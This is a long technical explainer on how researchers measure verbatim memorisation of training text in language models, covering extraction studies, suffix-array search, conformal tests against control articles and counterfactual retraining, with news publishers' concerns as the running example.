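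A search for copied strings can also miss what is wrong with a text. *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) includes part of a news story that GPT-2 generated about the real murder of a woman in 2013. In the story, the killer is a man who was actually a victim of the 2016 nightclub shooting in Orlando. It gives his age and describes him as the woman's husband, indicted by a grand jury. Both names appeared in the training data, but never in the same document.

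The 604 confirmed samples are 0.1% of the 600,000. Carlini and colleagues call this an extremely loose lower bound because they checked only 1,800. Google Research's *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* also attributes the limit to the need to check samples by hand.

GPT-2 had also memorised more than appeared in its free output. Carlini and colleagues took the 273 memorised samples that had started from web snippets and gave the model the same snippets again. It could not reliably reproduce any of the samples. When they instead supplied all the text up to the start of the memorised passage, as in a prefix-completion test, it reproduced nearly all of them.

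### Searching terabytes of text

Nasr and colleagues estimated that the GPT-2 study had verifiably recovered about 0.00001% of the model's training text, while prefix tests on other models suggested that they had memorised roughly 1% of theirs. Either random prompts rarely led models to produce memorised text, or the models had been producing it and nobody could check enough of the output. To find out which, Nasr and colleagues used a suffix array instead of checking the output by hand.

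A suffix is everything from some position in a text to its end. The word "banana" has six, one for each letter it can start from. In alphabetical order, counting positions from 0, they are:

| Suffix | Starts at position |
|---|---|
| a | 5 |
| ana | 3 |
| anana | 1 |
| banana | 0 |
| na | 4 |
| nana | 2 |

The array stores only the numbers in the right-hand column, because the letters can be read from the text. To look for "nan", a program starts in the middle of the list, at "anana". Since "nan" comes later in the alphabet, it discards the top half and tries "na", which is still too early, and then "nana", which begins with "nan". Each step halves the remaining list, so searching a text with a trillion positions takes about 40 steps. All occurrences of a string are next to each other in the list, as the two occurrences of "ana" are here, so the program can also count them.

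For a training set, the program joins all the documents into one long text and sorts its suffixes in the same way. Nasr and colleagues could then look up every stretch of a model's output. They counted a stretch as copied if it was at least 50 tokens long and appeared verbatim in the training text.

Because the search finds only exact copies, it would miss a recited market report with a wrong figure every 40 tokens.

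### What the open models copied

Nasr and colleagues prompted each model with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia until it had written a billion tokens. For models with public training data, they searched that data for copies of the output. For the others, including GPT-2 and LLaMA, they searched a substitute of about nine terabytes that combined the Pile, RedPajama, Dolma and RefinedWeb, a web collection used in training the Falcon models.

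The table shows the share of output tokens that lay in copied stretches, and how many different 50-token strings the copies contained.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Text searched | Share of output copied | Different 50-token strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-INCITE | 3 | Training data | 0.772% | 1,596,928 |
| RedPajama-INCITE | 7 | Training data | 1.438% | 2,899,995 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 | Training data | 0.220% | 591,475 |
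| Pythia | 6.9 | Training data | 0.548% | 1,281,172 |
| Pythia, deduplicated data | 6.9 | Training data | 0.596% | 1,313,758 |
| LLaMA | 7 | Substitute | 0.294% | 627,719 |
| LLaMA | 65 | Substitute | 0.789% | 2,934,762 |
| Mistral | 7 | Substitute | 0.515% | 1,322,674 |
| Falcon | 7 | Substitute | 0.069% | 101,585 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 | Substitute | 0.135% | 165,628 |

About one token in 70 of RedPajama 7B's output was part of a copy, compared with one in 340 for LLaMA 7B and one in 740 for GPT-2. This explains most of the original puzzle, since random prompts had been producing plenty of training text but the earlier study had no way to confirm it.

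The share alone can mislead, because a model that wrote out the same software licence thousands of times would have a high share while revealing almost nothing. The last column therefore counts different strings, but that number depends on how much the model writes. When Nasr and colleagues generated 500 times as much text from GPT-Neo 6B, they found more than 30 million different strings, about 50 times as many as before.

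The ranking of models can change with the amount of text they generate. After a billion tokens, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia had produced more memorised strings than GPT-Neo 6B (811,384 against 591,475). With much more output, Pythia began to repeat itself and GPT-Neo overtook it.

Nasr and colleagues tried to estimate how much memorised text each model would eventually output, using a method ecologists use to count the fish in a lake. Ecologists catch and mark some fish, return them, and see how many in a later catch are marked. If few are, the lake must hold many more. The method assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch, but a model outputs some passages far more readily than others, so the estimate is much too low. The Good-Turing estimator, which uses how often each string has appeared so far, did better. From the first billion tokens, it still predicted only about 3.6 million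 strings for GPT-Neo 6B, roughly a tenth of what the longer run produced.

The substitute collection makes the figures for LLaMA, Mistral and GPT-2 too low. If a model recites a page from its training data that is in none of the four collections, the search counts the passage as original writing. The same can happen when the collections hold a slightly different version. Nasr and colleagues are partly reassured because models mostly memorise text with many copies, at least one of which the substitute probably includes. That argument is reasonable for agency reports but weaker for an article that one newspaper published once, so the undercount is probably greatest for exclusive reporting.

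The search covered all of RedPajama's training data but only a stand-in for LLaMA's, so the gap between RedPajama 7B and LLaMA 7B does not show that RedPajama 7B memorised five times as much. Comparisons within one model family are safer, and LLaMA 65B copied 2.7 times as large a share as LLaMA 7B.

Some differences between model families are also too large for the substitute dataset to explain. The dataset included part of Falcon's training data, which should have raised Falcon's figure, yet Mistral 7B's share of copied text was more than seven times Falcon 7B's. Nasr and colleagues suggest that longer training leads to more copying.

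### Why the shares are not completion rates

The figures above, including LLaMA 7B's 0.294%, are shares of what the model wrote. They can't be compared directly with the completion rates in the previous section, which are shares of tested training passages that a model can recite, such as the 7% of randomly drawn passages that GPT-Neo 6B could finish.

If a model has memorised only one software licence and writes it out in one of every hundred samples, about 1% of its output would be copied, but its completion rate on news articles would be zero. Another model might have memorised thousands of articles that it recites only when given their opening sentences. A prefix test would find these articles easily, but random Wikipedia snippets would rarely make the model recite them, so the copied share of its output would be close to zero.

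The two percentages therefore cannot be converted into each other. The output shares also do not measure copying of news specifically, because Nasr and colleagues did not sort the open models' copied text by type.

### Both methods on the same passages

Nasr and colleagues compared free generation directly with the prefix test on GPT-Neo 6B. They took a set of sequences from the Pile that Carlini and colleagues had already put through the prefix test in their 2022 study, and checked which ones appeared in several hundred billion tokens of the model's free output.

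| | Appeared in free output | Did not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix test recovered it | 1,799 | 3,211 |
| Prefix test failed | 618 | 11,019 |

The prefix test recovered 5,010 of the 16,647 sequences (30.1%), and free generation recovered 2,417 (14.5%). The 30.1% is far above the 7% for randomly drawn passages, so the set probably contains many heavily repeated sequences, and neither figure is an estimate for the Pile as a whole.

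Together, the two methods found 5,628 memorised sequences. The prefix test found 89% of them and free generation 43%. Nasr and colleagues stress how well free generation did, since without using any of the true prefixes it recovered over a third of the sequences the prefix test found. But it needed a huge amount of output, while the prefix test made one attempt per sequence.

GPT-Neo can reproduce the 3,211 sequences that only the prefix test found, but it seldom starts them unprompted. Similarly, GPT-2 reliably repeated the snippets found in its output only when given the text that preceded them. A newspaper article that a model has stored is most likely to be among the passages that only a prefix test finds.

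Nasr and colleagues suspect that the prefix test missed the 618 sequences found only by free generation because it used greedy decoding, as it did when it missed the Pythia 12B passage. A passage may also appear in several documents after different openings, and the tester's prefix might not be the one most likely to make the model reproduce it.

Some of the 11,019 sequences that neither method found may also be memorised, since, as Cooper and colleagues point out, a given procedure does not extract everything a model has memorised. Capture-recapture, a method used to count fish, gives a rough estimate of about 6,700 memorised sequences in all, including about 1,100 that both methods missed. This estimate assumes that the two methods are independent. The true number is probably higher, because both find heavily repeated text more easily.

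For a publisher checking a particular article, the prefix test is better than free generation, ideally scored by probability instead of one greedy attempt. Free generation is useful for finding text that nobody would have thought to test, such as The Hill's headline lists.

### Empty prompts, ordinary sentences and prefixes

Random Wikipedia snippets are an unusual kind of prompt. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) measured how much the prompt affects copying in three base models whose full training text they could search. The models were Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on openly licensed English text; DFM Decoder, which continues Comma's training mainly on Danish; and OLMo 3 32B. For each kind of prompt, they collected 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens and counted those with a copied stretch of at least 50 tokens.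 The DFM Decoder figures below are for copies from its Danish training text.

| Prompt | Comma 7B | DFM Decoder 7B | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7% | 11.0% | 41.4% |
| One common word | 10.9% | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| Everyday sentence | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Unseen sentence similar to the training text | 2.1% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| First 50 tokens of a training document | 13.6% | 10.1% | 9.0% |

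These figures are shares of outputs, so they should not be compared with those of Nasr and colleagues, which are shares of tokens. All three models copied more often with no prompt than when given the true opening of a training document. Most of the unprompted copies were licences, code and templates. When Barmina and colleagues excluded output that looked like code, OLMo 3's unprompted figure fell from 41.4% to 8.7%, not far above the 6.3% it reached with prefixes.

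Prompting with ordinary sentences rarely led to copying, which suggests that someone who types a normal sentence into such a model will seldom get back a long stretch of training text. But these are base models, so the result may not hold for chat assistants.

In the Danish results, DFM Decoder reproduced, without a prompt, notices of sales, rentals, auctions and probate cases from 18th- and 19th-century newspapers. These notices would not worry a publisher today, and they follow a set formula, like the basket-trading sentence from Nikkei.

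When prompted with the true prefix of a document, Comma produced a copied stretch of at least 50 tokens in 13.6% of outputs, but it continued with the document's own next 50 tokens in only 2.15%. Most of the copied text came from other documents, so in a completion test, a match found by searching the whole training set does not show that the model has memorised the article in the prompt.

Searching a very large corpus also makes long accidental matches more likely. Barmina and colleagues searched OLMo 3's training text, about six trillion tokens, for their own prompt sentences. None appeared in full, but one shared 49 consecutive tokens with the training text. That is one token short of the threshold for copying and almost twice the longest overlap that Nasr and colleagues had found between news articles.

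## Comparing with articles the model never saw

Cooper and colleagues report in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that OLMo 2 32B, given 50 tokens of a Wikipedia article from its training data, predicts the next token correctly 65% of the time. On articles written after its training ended, it is correct 58% of the time. Most of the 65% therefore reflects ordinary competence in English, but a tester who tried only the training articles might attribute all of it to memorisation.

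Cooper and colleagues propose a matched comparison that runs the same test on control text, usually text published after the training cutoff. Only a score that stands out from the control scores counts as evidence of memorisation. Researchers had run such checks before, but mostly informally, to reassure themselves that unseen text scored low.

Without such a comparison, a test can wrongly indicate memorisation. Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a model has memorised a text if a computer search can find a prompt, shorter than the text, that makes the model write it. Llama 2 13B meets this standard for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing the shots you don't take. Using a slightly relaxed rule for success, Cooper and colleagues found that the model also meets it for a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made after a game in the 2026 NBA Finals, years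 after the model was trained. The prompt contained several words of the remark. Llama 2 may well have memorised Gretzky's line, but this method can't show that it did.

### The conformal test

Ranking the text in question among unseen texts turns the comparison into a formal test, which statisticians call a conformal test. Suppose a newspaper wants to know whether a model has memorised one of its articles, and has 99 articles published after the training cutoff to use as controls. Before looking at any results, the tester fixes the model, the lengths of the prefix and the reference, the decoding rule, the score and the false-positive rate. The false-positive rate is the chance of wrongly flagging an article the model never saw, and might be set at 5%, for example. A good score is the probability the model gives to the whole reference, as in the method of Hayes and colleagues.

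The tester then scores the 99 controls and the article in question, the candidate, in exactly the same way, and calculates

p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

where N is the number of controls. If p is no larger than the chosen false-positive rate, the tester claims that the model memorised the candidate. Otherwise the tester makes no claim.

If the model never saw the candidate, then the candidate is one more unseen article, and its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 1% chance of coming first and a 5% chance of being in the top five. The 1 in the formula counts the candidate itself. These chances are the same however the scores are distributed, which is useful because the probabilities of long passages can differ by dozens of orders of magnitude.

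| Controls scoring at least as high as the candidate | p | Claim at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.06 | No |

To be significant at the 5% level, the candidate must therefore score higher than the fifth-highest control. A tie isn't enough, because the tied control counts as scoring at least as high, which raises p to 0.06.

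The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 99 controls, p cannot fall below 0.01, so a tester who wants a false-positive rate of 0.1% needs at least 999. The false-positive rate is also an average over all the sets of controls the tester might have drawn, and one set may happen to contain easier articles than another. By Cooper and colleagues' formula, a test with 99 controls and a nominal rate of 5% has a true rate between about 1.7% and 10% in 95% of draws. With the 5,000 controls they used and a nominal rate of 0.1%, the range is 0.03% to 0.2%.

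The false-positive rate also applies to each article separately, so a publisher that tests 1,000 articles at 5% should expect about 50 false claims even if the model has seen none of them. To keep the chance of a single false claim at 5% across all 1,000, the simplest correction would require 19,999 controls. For a whole archive, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more practical because it limits the expected share of claims that are false. In its usual form, the procedure needs a score without ties, so it does not suit greedy decoding.

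Greedy decoding gives only two scores, match or no match. If the model recites the candidate and m of the N controls, the p-value is (m + 1)/(N + 1). If it fails on the candidate, the p-value is 1. The tester can't choose a stricter threshold, because the controls determine the only one available.

### Results for OLMo 2

Cooper and colleagues ran the comparison on OLMo 2, whose training data is public, so anyone can confirm what the model saw. They drew 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the training cutoff in December 2023, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. Every passage had a prefix of 50 tokens and a reference of 10 or 50 tokens. The table gives results for the 32B model with greedy decoding and exact matching. The false-positive floor is the (m + 1)/(N + 1) just described.

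| Reference length | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor | Floor as a share of the reproduced passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

The floor at ten tokens comes from 91 control articles that the model completed word for word without having seen them. At 50 tokens it completed only one, and that article's text turned out to be older than its date, so the 0.04% floor at that length is too high.

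A ten-token match is therefore weak evidence that a model memorised any particular article. The model matches text it cannot have memorised about a quarter as often as it matches training passages, so about a quarter of the matches on training passages can be expected without memorisation, and a match alone does not show whether it is one of them. A newspaper that found ten tokens of its own article in a model's output could not tell whether the model had memorised them or had guessed how a sentence about an election result usually ends.

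Shorter matches are more prone to false positives. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), Cooper objects to a study of book recall that counts every run of five or more words as recited text. The prompts in that study were summaries of the passage, so they could also have supplied some of the matching words. Running the same test on books published after the model's training date would have shown how much of the score came from such false positives, but the study did not do this. The researchers did vary the books used for additional training, but that tests whether the additional training caused the recall, not whether the model had seen the tested book before.

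Scoring passages by probability lets the tester choose the false-positive rate and compare passages of different lengths fairly. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a ten-token reference must have a probability above 0.95 to count as memorised, because many unseen ten-token passages are almost certain. A 50-token reference needs a probability of only about nine in a million. That is an average of 0.79 for each correct token, which the model almost never sustains over 50 tokens of text it hasn't seen. Cooper and colleagues subtract the false-positive rate from the share of training passages above the threshold and call the result the calibrated memorisation rate. It is 1.06% at 10 tokens and 2.64% at 50, so the longer references provide more evidence of memorisation even though the model recites them far less often.

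For the 7B model, the paper reports only probability-scoring results. The next table shows calibrated rates for 50-token references when the model samples from its whole vocabulary, after some faulty controls were removed. The 32B figure at 0.1% is therefore higher than the 2.64% above, which came from top-k sampling and the full set of controls.

| False-positive rate | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B | OLMo 2 32B |
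|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.74% | 3.68% | 3.70% |
| 1% | 7.62% | 9.08% | 11.38% |
| 10% | 15.78% | 19.82% | 23.22% |

With ten-token references, the 7B rate at 0.1% was 1.16%. These figures are not comparable with the greedy rates, but they help with a problem in the earlier comparisons of model size, which is that larger models also guess better. The larger model is run on the controls too, so its better guessing raises the threshold. The 7B rate is still about one percentage point below the 13B rate at the strictest level, so size has a real effect. The test finds no difference between 13B and 32B at that level, but it does at looser ones.

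### Later text that is not new

Cooper and colleagues found 12 faulty controls among the 5,000 through a manual check with help from AI agents. These were Wikipedia passages from 2024 that contained older text. Ten of the 12 were among the highest-scoring controls, as one would expect if the model had memorised the older text.

Even 12 passages in 5,000 can change the results at the strictest thresholds, because those thresholds depend on the few highest-scoring controls. At the lowest false-positive rate that 5,000 controls allow, about 0.02%, a candidate has to score higher than every control. At that level, the calibrated rate for the 32B model was 0.44% with the 12 passages included and 3.06% without them, about seven times as high.

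Contamination of this kind makes the test too cautious, so it misses memorised articles but does not produce false positives. Badly matched controls can produce false positives. If the unseen texts are harder to predict than the candidates for some reason other than memory, they score too low, the threshold drops, and the test flags articles that the model never memorised.

Two 2025 papers, *Language models may verbatim complete text they were not explicitly trained on* and *How much do language models memorize?*, argue that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorisation, since models can also complete text that was not in their training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that the unseen text in both studies was contaminated, because neither study removed near-copies of training text from it. A model that finishes a line of the US Constitution has very likely learned it from another copy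 in its training data.

The reply is persuasive for famous passages, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The medical abbreviations example at the start shows a model completing a long passage that it had not yet reached in training. In a matched comparison with similar lists of abbreviations as controls, the model would complete many of the controls too, so the candidate would not stand out.

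### Memorised text and text a user could obtain

A passage can clear the threshold and still be so unlikely that nobody will ever see the model write it. Cooper and colleagues show this with Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B. Their control was *The Secret of Secrets*, a 2025 novel from the same series. They scored every overlapping 50-token passage in both books, using the preceding 50 tokens as the prefix.

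This comparison has no false-positive rate because a single book is not a random sample and its overlapping passages are not independent. The threshold is the highest score in the later novel, rounded up to the next power of ten. Before setting it, the researchers removed passages that the novel had reused from earlier sources. This step is essential because the threshold depends on one passage, and a famous quotation could push it close to 1.

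The threshold was 10⁻²¹, which corresponds to an average probability of 0.38 for each correct token. No passage of the unseen novel reached it. By this standard, the model has memorised 68.5% of the characters in *The Da Vinci Code*.

By the formula for repeated tries, a passage right at the threshold would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing once. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, which the researchers give as an example of a realistic limit, only 12.3% of the book would appear verbatim, or 18.7% if up to five token edits are allowed. They propose to call text "extractably memorised" only if it clears the threshold and also appears within a stated number of tries. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* makes the practical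 point that text needing thousands or millions of attempts can be evidence of memorisation, but it is no evidence that an ordinary user would ever get that text.

The number of attempts needed also depends on the method. Random sampling wastes most of its attempts, and the search procedure in Cooper and colleagues' earlier paper on near-verbatim copies is more efficient. It extends each of 20 partial continuations with its 40 most probable next tokens, keeps the 20 most probable results, and repeats. After 50 tokens it returns 800 continuations, using roughly as much computation as 20 ordinary samples. On *The Da Vinci Code*, these contained the exact text of 10.4% of the book, including 1.8% that random sampling would not have reached in 100,000 attempts. A claim that text cannot be extracted therefore needs to specify the procedure as well as the number of attempts.

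### Choosing control articles for a newspaper

News articles vary more than Wikipedia entries, so a newspaper applying the test would have to choose its controls more carefully.

The first check on a control article is its publication date, which is useful only if the developer has published the model's training cutoff. *Delta N-gram* (2026), which describes a way to add new text to a model's memory, tests Qwen3.8 on 146 news articles about events in the second half of 2025. Qwen3.8's developers have not documented its cutoff, so the model may already have seen coverage of these events. The paper therefore also measures how well the model predicts each article with nothing added. This baseline suits the paper's purpose, but it would not make the articles valid controls for a memorisation test. For an open-data model such as OLMo 2, the tester can also search the training text for each control.

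The controls should also be the same kind of article as the candidates. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (2023) uses 13,371 New York Times articles from October 2023 to January 2024, labelled by section and type of material, and a tester could use these labels for matching. About 26% are reviews, editorials, obituaries and other pieces that aren't ordinary news. Comparing older news reports with the whole collection would therefore confuse the effects of genre with those of memorisation. The articles would work as controls for LLaMA 7B, whose web snapshots end in 2020, but most of them predate OLMo 2's cutoff.

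The tester should also select the candidate and control articles in the same way. If the candidates are stories that hundreds of sites reprinted, controls drawn at random from the newspaper's website are a poor comparison, because widely reprinted stories are more likely to be agency reports in a standard style. Each article should supply only one passage, since passages from the same article are not independent.

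Quotations can contaminate a control, as older text did in the Wikipedia sample. A 2026 article may quote a 1990 speech, a statute or the newspaper's own earlier reporting. Subscription notices and copyright lines cause the same problem, so the tester should strip them from both groups. In a test with 99 controls, five passages of site boilerplate that the model reproduces with near certainty are enough to prevent almost any claim at the 5% level. Cooper and colleagues looked up their highest-scoring controls on the web, which would also work for news. The tester should write down the removal rule in advance, because someone who hopes to prove memorisation has an incentive to remove every control that scores well.

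Agency copy causes a similar problem, since a new report often repeats background paragraphs from an old one. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025), a study of how newspapers covered mpox, excluded every article that contained "associated press", "reuters" or "wired". It then compared the remaining articles in pairs and treated a pair as duplicates when 95% of one article's words also occurred in the other. The keyword rule is crude, because it also removes original reporting that merely cites Reuters. The pairwise comparison works in both directions, so it can detect a short report that an editor has absorbed into a longer one. If a tester removes agency copy from the unseen articles but not from the candidates, the two groups no longer match.

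New topics are probably the hardest problem. Later articles mention ministers, companies and wars that were not in the training data, and the model gives those names low probabilities. The controls then score too low for a reason unrelated to memorisation, and the test identifies too many articles as memorised. Controls from soon after the cutoff reduce the gap, but they are also the riskiest to use if the cutoff is uncertain, because the model may have been trained on them. A tester can also score both groups with an older model that was trained on neither. If the candidates already score higher there, the groups are not comparable.

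Some researchers avoid relying on publication dates by inventing the text. *FictionalQA* (2025) provides fictional documents for memorisation studies. Before the models were trained on these documents, they completed almost none of the final 50-token passages exactly, and the rate stayed near zero for documents held back from training. Invented articles cannot already be in the training data, but they would be fair controls for news only if they were as formulaic as news, which would need checking.

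Whether to compare against later market reports depends on the claim being tested. In the Nikkei study, the model reproduced a sentence about basket trading with the wrong sum, apparently from a template. Later market reports would probably contain the same sentence with other figures. Cooper and colleagues count a near-copy of training text as seen, so by their definition those reports are contaminated and the tester should remove them. The candidate would then be more likely to pass, but passing would show only that the model had stored the sentence. If the claim concerns one particular day's article, the later reports should stay in, because they show what the model can write from the template alone.

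### Tests on news so far

Nobody appears to have published a conformal test on news articles. In the closest experiment, *Extracting Memorized Training Data via Decomposition*, Su, Vellore and colleagues (2024) asked two unnamed commercial chat models for sentences from 3,723 New York Times articles published between 2015 and 2023, and from 900 published in 2024, after both models' training cutoffs. The table gives the share of articles for which the output shared any wording with the article, and the share for which it contained at least one complete sentence in the right place. Sentences had to be at least eight words long, and boilerplate did not count.

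| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| First model, some overlap | 49% | 35% |
| First model, exact sentence | 0.48% | 0% |
| Second model, some overlap | 31% | 28% |
| Second model, exact sentence | 0.21% | 0.11% |

Overlapping wording is nearly useless as a sign of memorisation, because it is almost as common for articles the models cannot have seen. For the second model, overlap averaged 1.5% of the text for articles from after the cutoff and 0.88% for those from before it.

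The exact sentences are stronger evidence for the first model. It produced an exact sentence from 18 of the older articles and none of the later ones. By the formula for greedy decoding, 900 controls without a match give a floor of 1/901, or 0.11%, well below the model's 0.48% rate on the older articles. The second model produced an exact sentence from 8 older articles and 1 later one. Its floor is 2/901, or 0.22%, slightly above its rate on the older articles, so this gives no evidence of memorisation. These calculations are rough, because the older articles span nine years and the later ones a single year, and the training data of both models is secret.

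Other checks on news are less strict still. Schwarzschild and colleagues tried their prompt search on Associated Press sentences published after the training cutoff and had no false successes. Cooper and colleagues point out that those checks used only Pythia models, whereas the main results came from Llama 2 and Phi-1.5, and that news agency sentences are a poor match for the famous quotations being tested. *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* compares older and newer New York Times articles, but it uses only about 100 of each, too few for a strict false-positive rate.

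### When an article fails the test

A model may have memorised an article even if the test gives a high p-value. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, more than 96% of the Wikipedia passages known to be in OLMo 2 32B's training data did not meet the threshold. The model had probably memorised some of these, but a 50-token prefix did not elicit them. Because the test limits false positives but not false negatives, its rates are lower bounds on how much a model has memorised.

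A tester can legitimately try several prefixes on each article, because one may bring out a passage that another missed. But trying twenty and reporting only the one that worked would give an unseen article twenty chances to pass. The tester can instead score each tested article and each control by its best prefix out of the twenty. The extra chances then raise the scores of both groups, and the false-positive rate stays at the level the tester chose.

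## Removing a text from training and testing again

Control articles show how well a model predicts news it has never seen, but some articles are easier to predict than others. To find out whether a model would have written a particular article's words anyway, a tester needs an otherwise identical model that was not trained on that article. Researchers either train such a model or approximate it with a version saved earlier in training.

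### Four hundred models, with and without each article

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, call the difference between the two kinds of model counterfactual memorisation. For a text x it is

mem(x) = E[M(f, x) | x in S] − E[M(f, x) | x not in S]

where S is a randomly drawn part of the training data, f is a model trained on S, and E is the average over many such models. M is the share of the text's tokens that the model predicts correctly when it has the true text up to that point. If models trained on an article predict 70% of its tokens and the other models predict 40%, the score is 0.30.

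Two training runs differ by chance, and that difference can hide the effect of one document, so a single pair of models is not enough. Training new models for every document would take far too much computation. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of a collection. Any document is in the training data of about 100 of them and missing from about 300, so the same 400 models can be used to score every document.

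One of their three collections was the first two million or so articles of RealNews, the set of web news described earlier. The models had about 112 million parameters and went through their data 60 times. By the end they predicted 47.6% of the tokens in their training articles and 31.1% in articles held back for checking. These are some of the scores:

| RealNews text | Counterfactual memorisation |
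|---|---|
| Item in capital letters about an American Jewish Congress report | 0.65 |
| Recipe for pork soup with noodles | 0.58 |
| Report on a Texas school that withdrew a student's suspension | 0.28 |
| Notice about new stock options in Digital Realty Trust | 0.036 |
| The same notice about Abercrombie & Fitch | 0.036 |

Oddly formatted text scored highest, followed mostly by reports of particular events. The options notices scored near zero because a model trained on similar notices can predict a new one almost as well as one it has trained on.

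Even the Texas report's score is far from recitation. A gain of 28 points over the average of 31% means that the model gets about six tokens in ten right, so it would go wrong within a few words. The models also trained on each article 60 times, far more than a large model usually does. About 85% of the RealNews articles never scored above 0.2 during training.

Among the roughly 38,000 articles that had a near-duplicate in the collection, those with more near-duplicates tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.39). If an agency report has ten other copies, a model trained on a random quarter of the data has about a 94% chance of being trained on at least one of them, even when the copy under test is left out. Both groups of models have then been trained on the wording, so the difference between them almost vanishes. A model could reproduce such a report perfectly while the report's score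 stayed near zero, because the score measures only what one copy contributed. A completion test measures whether the model can reproduce the wording, whichever copy it came from.

Zhang and colleagues used the same 400 models to measure how much training on one text improves accuracy on another, which they call counterfactual influence. Training on one site's copy of an agency report about the former pope Benedict XVI raised accuracy on another site's nearly identical copy by 12 percentage points. The gain was 7 points for two slightly different reports of the same ice hockey game, and 4 points for two reports of a turkey recall, one much more detailed than the other. A model can therefore do better on an article it never trained on because it trained on a competitor's report of the same event.

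This design is impractical for models with 7 billion parameters, because it would require training hundreds of them for one experiment. The definition is still used, and *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates it, but tests on larger models need a way to build the comparison with less computation.

### Branching from a saved checkpoint

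Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, start from a checkpoint, a version of Pythia that its developers saved partway through training. They continue training from it in two separate runs. The control model gets the next stretch of the original data, and the treatment model gets the same data with a few new passages inserted at fixed intervals. The two models share nearly all their training, so any difference on those passages comes from the insertions.

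The researchers needed passages that were new to Pythia, so they took 100, each 256 tokens long, from sources published after the Pile was compiled, including BBC News and Wikipedia, and checked that none shared more than 50 characters with the Pile. They also made a copy of each with its tokens in random order.

To see what a single exposure does, Huang and colleagues put a passage into the first batch of training examples and tested the model every 10 steps for 200 steps. At the largest batch size tested, 128 examples, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could recite at most about 12 tokens of an ordinary passage. It could recite about 5 tokens of a shuffled passage, whatever the batch size. Memorisation was easier in this set-up than in real training because the learning rate was about twice as high and batches had at most 128 examples instead of 1,024. The model recited less of the ordinary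 passages as batches grew, so they conclude that a model of this size or smaller is extremely unlikely to memorise an arbitrary passage from one exposure.

The models did learn the passages with repetition. The 2.8-billion-parameter model could reproduce longer stretches after 20 occurrences than the 160-million-parameter model, and models branched from later checkpoints reproduced more than those branched from earlier ones. Ordinary passages were mostly easier to memorise than shuffled ones, which suggests that a model memorises a text partly by using what it has already learned about the language. The results are consistent with the Hubble experiment, where exact recall became measurable at 16 copies.

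### Passages that only seem to have been learned once

Some tests find passages that a model can recite even though they are rare in its training data. Huang and colleagues drew a million passages from the Pile and found about 9,000 that Pythia 6.9B could recite for at least 32 tokens. In a sample of these, 94% occurred at least once per five million training examples, or about 20 times in the whole set. The researchers read the remaining 6% and sorted them into four types.

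| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | Computer code in which the prompt supplies the name that changes |
| Variation | 21% | A Bible verse or court rule that exists in many slightly different printings |
| Induction | 17% | Rows of numbers that count upwards |
| Composition | 8% | Common phrases combined by a rule that the prompt sets |

The last type includes a passage of medical abbreviations. Stanford AI Lab found that Pythia 6.9B could complete it before the model had been trained on that passage. The prompt explains AST, a liver enzyme, and begins to give its older name, SGOT. The model writes out "serum glutamic oxaloacetic transaminase" and then treats ALT and SGPT the same way.

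A checkpoint test is more convincing when the earlier version of the model completes the passage than when it fails. If it succeeds, the model did not need the later training on the passage to complete it. If it fails, the model may have learned the passage afterwards, but the earlier version is also weaker in general and may have been worse at guessing. The earlier version may also have already trained on another copy, in which case its success shows only that the later copy was not needed.

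A model can correctly predict some words in a memorised passage without having memorised them. Huang and colleagues examined 2,000 tokens from passages that a small treatment model could recite, and the control model predicted about a quarter of them correctly. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), another study of Pythia, found that code samples classed as memorised often contained boilerplate, and it questions whether a strict 32-token match is a robust definition of memorisation.

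Deleting a passage from a finished model would take even less compute, but the available methods do not delete it reliably. Huang and colleagues applied three of them to the smallest GPT-Neo to remove 50-token continuations that it could recite. They then tried prompts that started or ended at a different point, or had a word replaced by a similar one. After two of the methods, the model could still recite 22% of the passages in full with the original prompt and 56% with the altered ones. A model treated this way cannot substitute for one that never trained on the text.

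### Filtering the training data and starting again

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, removed memorised passages from the training data and retrained the model from scratch. They used the GPT-2 architecture at four sizes and 33.6 billion tokens of the FineWeb-Edu collection. They first trained a model on all the data, then gave it the first 25 tokens of every document and compared its output with the next 25. The 1.6-billion-parameter model, about the size of the largest GPT-2, reproduced those next 25 tokens exactly for 151,598 documents.

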